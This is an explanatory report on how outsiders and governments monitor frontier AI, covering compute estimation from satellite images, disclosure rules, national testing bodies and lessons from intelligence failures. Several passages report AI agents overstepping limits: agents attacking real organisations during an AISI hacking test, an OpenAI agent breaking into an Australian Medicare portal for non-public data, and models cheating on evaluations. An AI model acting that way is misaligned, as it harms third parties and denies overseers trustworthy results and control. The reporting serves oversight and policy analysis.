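The gap between the models companies have and the models they release may widen. Of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and 20% expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models trained on its outputs. Public releases would then be a lagging indicator of what the most capable models can do.

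### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies against 100 indicators. The average score was 40, with IBM at the top and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom, according to aicatnews' summary of the paper.

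The average in the previous edition was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Participation also affects the scores. Seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the team had to compile the other six, including those on Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). In the previous edition, developers used the process to disclose previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators each. A low score can therefore mean that a company ignored the questionnaire, although ignoring it is also evidence of how open the company is.

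The model-sharing company Hugging Face searched for evidence of which chips developers had used and found none for at least 40% of top models (*AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*). Some information now goes only to governments and selected evaluators. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* describes uneven progress on public disclosure and a shift towards private disclosure.

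### From cooling fans to compute

A data centre is hard to hide. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat shows roughly how much power a building can use. Epoch AI looks for sites in news reports, permits and satellite images. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then uses three steps:

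computing power supply = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = computing power supply ÷ power per chip, including its share of other equipment

compute = number of chips × performance per chip

The overhead in the first step allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch expresses compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

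Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one zone that had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, which left four buildings. To see which were running, they checked satellite images for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that appear around fans when the blades are moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the share of server racks in use at about 76%.

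The table follows the estimate through each step. The ranges carry forward only the 1.4-fold error in the cooling step.

| Step | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling on four buildings gives the power they could support | 286 MW | 204–400 MW |
| About 76% of the racks are in use | 216 MW | 154–302 MW |
| Three of the four buildings are running | 170 MW | 121–238 MW |
| Each chip needs about 1.5 kW | 113,000 chips | 81,000–158,000 |
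| Each chip equals about 0.72 of an H100 | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 58,000–113,000 |

The later steps add more error. The 76% is a reported figure for the whole Horinger area, not for these buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred the types of chip from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. Their 90% range for the final figure is 36,000 to 141,000. The cooling error alone would give a 90% range of about 53,000 to 125,000, if such errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The later steps therefore widen the range mostly at the low end, perhaps because a building can have plenty of cooling and few chips.

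SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre by compute, has about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. The best estimate for Horinger is 7% of that, with a range of 3% to 13% if the Colossus figure is exact. Horinger is therefore clearly far smaller, even though nobody outside Huawei can say whether it holds 50,000 H100-equivalents or 120,000. Its share of Colossus 2's power is higher, at about 18%, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Comparing only the two sites' power supplies would therefore understate the gap in compute by more than half.

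The comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't show how the two countries compare overall. At least two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger mainly uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and Cottier and Bye estimate that it had used only 11% of those Huawei had sold.

Independent figures support the method. At Google's site in Omaha, the cooling model gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. At Colossus 2, Epoch counted 121 chillers that could support about 200 MW, and a SpaceX share-sale filing later put the first group of processors at about 210 MW (Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*). But the model also gave an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, because analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans visible from above.

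Construction also gives outsiders advance notice of new computing capacity. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch expects another building to start in early 2028 and bring the site to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Such dates can slip because builders sometimes pause work or change plans.

### Accounts, shipments and job advertisements

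Satellite images of a data centre rarely show who is using its chips. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its compute (Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*). An analyst who credited each data centre to its owner would have overestimated the compute available to SpaceX and underestimated the compute available to Anthropic.

Company accounts and statements fill some of these gaps. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). The conversion assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia sold that year. The range for Google DeepMind is much wider, from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products (Epoch AI's *Introducing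 the AI Chip Users explorer*).

Outsiders can learn more from chip shipments about the whole industry than about any one company. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total compute shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*), so counting chips alone would have understated the growth in compute.

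Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans earlier than its financial accounts do. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* links to a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI. A burst of advertisements for chip designers would suggest a new hardware project, but an advertisement doesn't show that the company hired anyone. Prices are also ambiguous, since a low price may mean that a developer has found a cheaper way to run a model or that it is selling at a loss to win customers. Public code repositories, such as the one for OpenAI's Codex, show a company's work in detail, but most of its code is private.

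### What DeepSeek had shown before January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, and Nvidia's share price fell 17% in a day. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) calls DeepSeek's emergence a strategic shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.

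Much of the evidence against that assumption was already public. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before American export controls began in October 2022. DeepSeek's researchers described the cluster in an August 2024 paper. Their May 2024 paper on an earlier model, V2, explained how they had cut the memory needed to run it. DeepSeek charged so little for V2 that Chinese rivals lowered their own prices. In November 2024, DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model.

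The most informative document was the technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, which DeepSeek published in late December. It let readers estimate the training compute with a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) for each token (a word fragment) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 trillion trillion operations. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, so each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, or a sixth of its theoretical 8-bit maximum. Real training runs always fall well short of the maximum, so the reported chip-hours are consistent with the estimated number of operations.

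DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was the rental value of the chip-hours used for training, at $2 each. DeepSeek's report said that this excluded earlier research and experiments, so the full cost of building the company's capabilities was higher.

The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote about V2's low costs in May 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder that November. AI researchers were discussing V3 within days of its release. Policymakers in Washington and investors were therefore surprised largely because they had not been paying attention. However, outsiders could not learn from the papers how many chips DeepSeek had in total. Purchases of the H800 were not necessarily a sign of smuggling, because Nvidia had reduced the chip's networking speed to satisfy the first export controls, which made it legal to sell in China until late 2023 (ChinaTalk's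 *How Much Compute Does China Have?*).

DeepSeek's hardware has since become harder to follow. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek is widely reported to be training models on Huawei chips, but that DeepSeek's model documents don't mention this. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relies on unnamed sources. Epoch's projection for Horinger implies that the planned chip, the Ascend 950DT, is worth about half an H100, so the whole cluster would have about 78,000 H100-equivalents, close to Horinger's current size.

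### Where outside estimates fail

Even a perfect count of chips would not reveal a better training method. If algorithmic efficiency improves about 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company with a one-year lead in methods could match a rival that has nearly three times its compute.

Rented and scattered computing is also hard for outsiders to track. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range so wide that it mainly shows how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows. Epoch estimates that its data-centre database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and says that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

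Estimates of total capacity vary just as widely. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published figures for China's data centres differ by a factor of 15. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities and put the total above 24 GW. However, their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of data and benefits if free estimates look unreliable.

Some organisations deliberately mislead outsiders. Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) equates their total computing power to that of about 1 million H100s, far more than the highest estimates for smuggled chips. An analyst who looked only at legal sales and factories in China would have missed these dies.

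Concealment is harder when outsiders can combine several kinds of evidence. In April 2026, campaigners suing xAI believed it had 33 gas turbines at a site in Mississippi. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and the data company Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have added some turbines between the counts, but investigators can use a gap that large to decide where to look next.

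### Measuring AI research automation from outside

Chan and colleagues name two of their 14 metrics as feasible starting points for outsiders: the number of AI researchers at each company and how companies divide their compute. Professional profiles and job advertisements give a rough headcount. A fall in headcount could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it could also follow a funding problem. Headcount may even rise until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while they do the tasks that AI cannot.

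Estimates of a company's total compute are useful, but they don't show how much of it goes to AI agents doing research. Spending figures help a little. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* uses press reports of Anthropic's projections for 2025, which imply total expenses of $9.7 billion. That includes about $4.1 billion for research and training compute, about $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for everything else.

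These figures put a lower limit on the capital share, the proportion of research spending that goes on compute. If the whole $2.9 billion had gone to research staff and other research costs, the share would have been 4.1/7.0, or 59%. It was probably higher, since some of that money must have gone to sales, offices and lawyers. Repeating the calculation each year would reveal any large changes in the share, but not whether automation had caused them.

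Outsiders can also estimate improvements in compute efficiency when developers publish a model's size, training data and scores. But without company records, they have almost no way to measure how often AI makes important research decisions, how many defects reviewers miss, or how often AI systems try to sabotage an experiment.

Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosures that would narrow the gap without revealing trade secrets. A company could publish the share of its internal AI use that runs on models with privileged research tasks, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. It could also say whether its models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Outsiders would learn a lot about automation if that changed from hours to days, while competitors would learn very little they could copy.

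## How do governments and international bodies monitor frontier AI?

Governments can learn things that outside researchers cannot, because they can ask companies for unreleased models or pass laws that require companies to report. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early case for monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They thought AI kept surprising governments because officials had no regular measurements of it and relied on slow, occasional meetings of experts.

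Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI systems continuously, count research papers, record cases of harm, and track who controls the necessary chips, data and talent. Their example of such testing was a 2019 study by NIST, the US standards agency, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed unequally across demographic groups. They wanted governments to do the core work themselves so that officials would learn enough to interpret the results.

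An earlier proposal for government monitoring of AI ruled out privileged access to companies, with a footnote limiting officials to what an ordinary customer could find out. This was reasonable when companies published much of their research, but it would now leave a government months behind, because companies use their newest models internally before selling them. Britain and the United States have since set up institutes that test unreleased models.

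### Four national and regional bodies

| Body | Access to models | Legal powers over developers | What it publishes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Before release, if the developer agrees | None | Trends, some test results, an incident report | Developers can refuse |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Before release, if the developer agrees | None | Few recent results | Little money, no permanent head |
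| EU AI Office | Can demand access to models on the EU market | Can require information and fine companies | Guidance, but not companies' confidential reports | Enforcement powers date only from August 2026 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Companies must submit public services for assessment | Can block or penalise a service | Lists of registered services | Concentrates on content, not capability |

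The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends were steep:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
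|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Just over 10% completed, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | 5% success, 2023 | 60%, 2025 |

AISI also tested whether models help people without scientific training write instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio of 4.7 doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. Writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out in a laboratory.

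The report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months or less. By May 2026, AISI had found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. It then found that the computing budget it chose for each test affected both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress, and that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. The general direction is well supported, but eight months isn't a reliable constant for planning.

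Testing has also created risks. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI disclosed the incident itself and later examined why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had tried to attack other people's software supply chain.

AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that this doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. A month later the committee still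 listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

### Less public testing in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which let evaluators see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

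By November the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Two former officials, who asked not to be named, said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this arrangement could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

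The centre still does some public work. In July AISI published a joint assessment with the centre, which found the Chinese model Kimi K3 behind leading American models at hacking. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). Guidance on running tests helps other evaluators, but the public can't use it to find out what the newest models can do.

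Some of the testing is deliberately secret. An executive order of June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to any model above a classified threshold before selected partners receive it. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to license models. Developers can therefore decline. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

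There are good reasons to keep the details of hacking tests secret. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money.

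### Legal powers in Europe and China

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of the four bodies over general-purpose models themselves. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law applies to models on the European market, but it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company uses only internally.

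The Cyberspace Administration of China can stop a generative AI service before it reaches the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register any such service that could influence public opinion. The tests cover issues such as discrimination and privacy, but emphasize politically forbidden content. The rules exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. Registration therefore reveals which services are about to launch, but very little about whether a laboratory has a model that can automate research or break into computers.

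### What companies must report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It called for companies to publish more, outsiders to check their claims, and a system for reporting harm after release, because even well-designed safety rules will not prevent every serious failure. The report did not endorse any particular bill, but California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, contains several of these ideas.

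| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives incident reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State emergency services office | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet duties that are in force | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

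SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to release a report with each new frontier model. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. About every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential, but they give the state regular information about models that customers cannot use.

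The main weakness of SB 53 as a warning system is that its definition of an incident may exclude near misses, which are the most useful incidents for early warning. Most of the definition's categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, though one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

Under the EU code, a company has two days to file a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the AI Act, but must show in another way that they do.

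### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files.

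OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

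| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have brought the report forward by 26 days and a 15-day rule by 14. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because such deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. They can even give a company a reason not to look very hard for incidents. To shorten the 54-day interval, the longest part of the delay, companies would have to monitor their agents as the agents work.

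SB 53 would probably not have helped Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Even if the breach had met the law's definition of a reportable incident, the report would have gone to an office in California.

The breach did little harm, but it showed that an agent with an ordinary research task might attack a government system when it could not get the data another way. Other governments could have used that information in June to check their own portals. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by about 70% in 83 days, the time between the breach and the email. Better models had therefore probably overtaken the one involved by the time Australia learned what it had done.

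The nine days inside government also show that even a prompt incident report can fail as a warning if it arrives in a general inbox. The Australian AI Safety Institute was an obvious place to send a copy. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that, without better monitoring, AI would surprise policymakers and lead them into hurried lawmaking. AI has since surprised them, but it is too early to tell whether the legislation will be hurried.

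### International reports and panels

National institutes have access to different models and publish different amounts, so international bodies try to produce a shared assessment. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025. Its advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report does not endorse any policy.

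In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues added shorter "key updates" to the International AI Safety Report because AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". A second followed in November, before the next full report in February 2026. Even the updates can become outdated quickly. The October update put the longest time horizon at just over two hours, and by December METR's estimate for a newer model was nearly five hours. The report relies on existing research, so it can't reveal a model unknown to its writers. It is more useful for showing what experts from many countries accept than for giving the first warning.

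The OECD has two tools for more regular tracking. Its AI capability indicators, first released in 2025, compare AI with people on nine scales, such as language, creativity and handling objects, each with five levels. They are easier for a minister to understand than a benchmark score, but AI can improve a great deal without moving up a level. The OECD's incident monitor automatically searches the news for reports of harm. It could not have found the Medicare breach before September because no news reports of it existed until then.

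The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The panel can include members from countries with no AI institute, but it has no right to inspect a model or a company's records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the closest outside observation now comes from private evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each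 organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators like these could spot a change months before the public sees a new model. They could also check whether a company searches its agents' past runs for incidents like the Medicare breach. But METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation, unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers. Redactions can also prevent readers from checking a published finding, as happened with METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.

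### Should companies tell the public or an agency?

People who want AI companies to disclose more disagree about who should receive the information. One approach would follow central banks, which can compel commercial banks to hand over data in confidence and use it to judge the risk to the whole financial system. A bank is unlikely to choose to publish a list of its worst loans, because frightened customers might withdraw their money. AI companies have similar reasons to hide internal incidents and figures on how much AI speeds up their research. Some details, such as a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards, would also help attackers if they were made public.

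*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with protection for whistleblowers. It warns that without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. This is a reason to report the information to the government, but not necessarily to the public.

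According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra sees the appeal of confidential reporting but thinks public disclosure would probably be more useful. Nobody yet knows which indicators matter most or how to read them, so researchers need to debate the data openly. A small agency without enough technical staff might interpret the evidence too slowly. It might also struggle to convince the public and other policymakers, who would not have seen the data behind its warnings. Cotra asks how governments could have contained COVID-19 if they alone had held the epidemiological data.

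The American centre's recent history supports Cotra's worry about relying on one agency. It had excellent access, but it lost its director and stopped publishing within a few months. The comparison with central banks is also weak for the British and American institutes, which lack a central bank's power to compel disclosure. They offer companies confidentiality without getting complete information in return. The EU AI Office is closer to the central-bank model, and its first years of enforcement will be a better test of that model.

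Mogensen and Stockton also describe a compromise in which a third party collects figures from each company and publishes only an industry-wide number. Cotra doubts that this would keep the companies anonymous, because there are so few of them. If three companies contributed to an average, for example, each could use its own figure to work out the combined total of its two rivals.

A better compromise is to decide what to publish based on what it would reveal. AISI already publishes trends in dangerous abilities while withholding the details of its riskiest tests. Companies could likewise publish the date and general nature of an incident within days and give the technical details only to the affected organisation and a government agency. The hardest case is information about AI research automation, which companies guard closely for commercial reasons. Cotra's argument is also strongest here,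 because a rapid acceleration would appear inside the companies first and nobody has enough experience to say what results should cause alarm.

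## Why do warning signs often become clear only afterwards?

After a surprise, investigators usually find that somebody had evidence of it beforehand. There are three common explanations. The evidence may have been buried in a much larger amount of irrelevant or misleading information. It may look clearer now than it did then, because people who know the outcome misremember what they expected. Or people may have noticed the evidence but disagreed about its meaning, or declined to act. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, better filtering of reports doesn't help if an official has already read the right report and rejected it.

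### Pearl Harbor: too much information or too little?

American analysts broke a Japanese diplomatic code in the summer of 1940, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, yet Japan's attack on Hawaii in December 1941 took the United States by surprise. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) gave what became the standard explanation, that the signals of an attack were hidden in a mass of noise. In September 1941, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of the harbour. That request now reads like preparation for a bombing raid, but Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships in other ports.

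The political scientist Erik Dahl disagrees and thinks the Americans had failed to collect information specific enough to act on, according to *Constructing Cassandra*, Burkett's 2017 review for a CIA journal. A National Security Agency history in the series *United States Cryptologic History* supports this. Analysts in Hawaii could not read the Japanese navy's operational code, and colleagues in the Philippines read a few current messages in it, all about ship movements. The Hawaii team could still identify individual warships from their radio call signs, until Japan abruptly changed its procedures about three weeks before the attack.

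Both accounts can be right because they concern different questions. From July 1941 the Hawaii team reported that Japanese forces were gathering for operations in the south, which was good evidence that war was coming. But Japan would have made most of those preparations even if it had planned to attack only Southeast Asia, so the likelihood ratio between "Southeast Asia and Hawaii" and "Southeast Asia only" was close to 1. Similarly, an AI analyst can have plenty of evidence that models are getting better at hacking but almost none about which system an agent will break into.

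### Misremembering what one expected

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. Students read a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of these outcomes had occurred.

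| Outcome | Average probability from students told no outcome | Average from students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students judged each outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, including the three outcomes that hadn't. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the effect persisted. Telling an inquiry to ignore what happened next is therefore unlikely to be enough to remove the effect.

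Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then studied memories of real predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months later, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. About three-quarters recalled higher probabilities than they had actually given for events they thought had happened. The bias was more common after several months than after two weeks.

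The participants were students with nothing at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a minister or an AI researcher. But someone with a reputation to protect has more reason to misremember, and there is no obvious reason expertise would prevent it.

### Hearing the warning and rejecting it

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that the main cause of major intelligence failures is the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Grabo's cases from Korea and Czechoslovakia fit this description, as does Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, recounts that Charles Allen, the American official responsible for warning, issued a "warning of war" and took satellite images of the Iraqi buildup to the White House's National Security Council about a week beforehand. The administration took no pre-emptive action.

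Leaders sometimes have good reasons to doubt warnings. The Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff had been wrong in May, and Betts reports that this left him without the credibility to challenge intelligence officers in the autumn. Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was about to break out. The researcher boasted of having been wrong only twice, a success rate of about 96%, but the two errors were the world wars.

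Betts considers such failures inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and most reforms create new problems. Appointing a devil's advocate, for example, may only teach people to discount whoever has that job. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of a later book by Betts, gives the example of centres that bring together analysts from several agencies, which helps information flow but reduces competition between rival analyses. Betts still favours small improvements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007). "Inevitable" here means that some large failures will happen, which leaves open how many a good system could prevent.

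Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, sides with Betts against Dahl and thinks how leaders receive warnings matters more than better information. Pearl Harbor seems to me weak evidence for that view, since even a receptive admiral could have learned little about Hawaii from the messages his staff could read.

### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

Betts was writing about leaders and their advisers. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applies a similar worry to everyone who might need to prepare for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, builds the argument from four premises:

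1. People in groups often ignore an ambiguous danger because they fear looking foolish.
2. A fire alarm frees them by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.
3. A major technology looks distant to almost everyone, including experts, until shortly before it arrives.
4. People can dispute the meaning of any AI milestone short of AGI itself.

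So no milestone will make it common knowledge that AGI is near and that it is time to act. Anyone who waits for such a milestone will wait until it is too late to help much.

The first premise rests on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. Yudkowsky supports the second premise by pointing out that people find it easier to respond to a fire alarm than to smoke under a door, even though the alarm is weaker evidence of fire.

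Experts can misjudge how close a breakthrough is, even when they are working on it themselves. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before the brothers flew. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and oversaw the first one three years later. The timing of a breakthrough depends on what the leading project knows, and most experts are not part of that project. These examples show that such forecasts can be badly wrong, but Yudkowsky chose them for that reason. To judge how unreliable the forecasts are in general, we would also have to count the technologies that experts correctly called distant.

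The fourth premise is the most specific to AI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that a computer could play excellent chess without much general ability. After each new success, a sceptic can say that the task didn't require much general ability either, and will sometimes be right.

### Do fire alarms work that way?

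Grace (2021), a researcher who studies AI forecasting, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubts that a fire alarm overcomes this fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then responded readily to a person in a vest.

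Katja Grace suggests that fire alarms work through several weaker mechanisms. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and provide evidence that doesn't depend on one person smelling smoke. In schools and offices, an authority has also decided in advance that everyone must leave when the alarm sounds. The authority made that rule before there was any smoke, so it had no reason to fear looking frightened.

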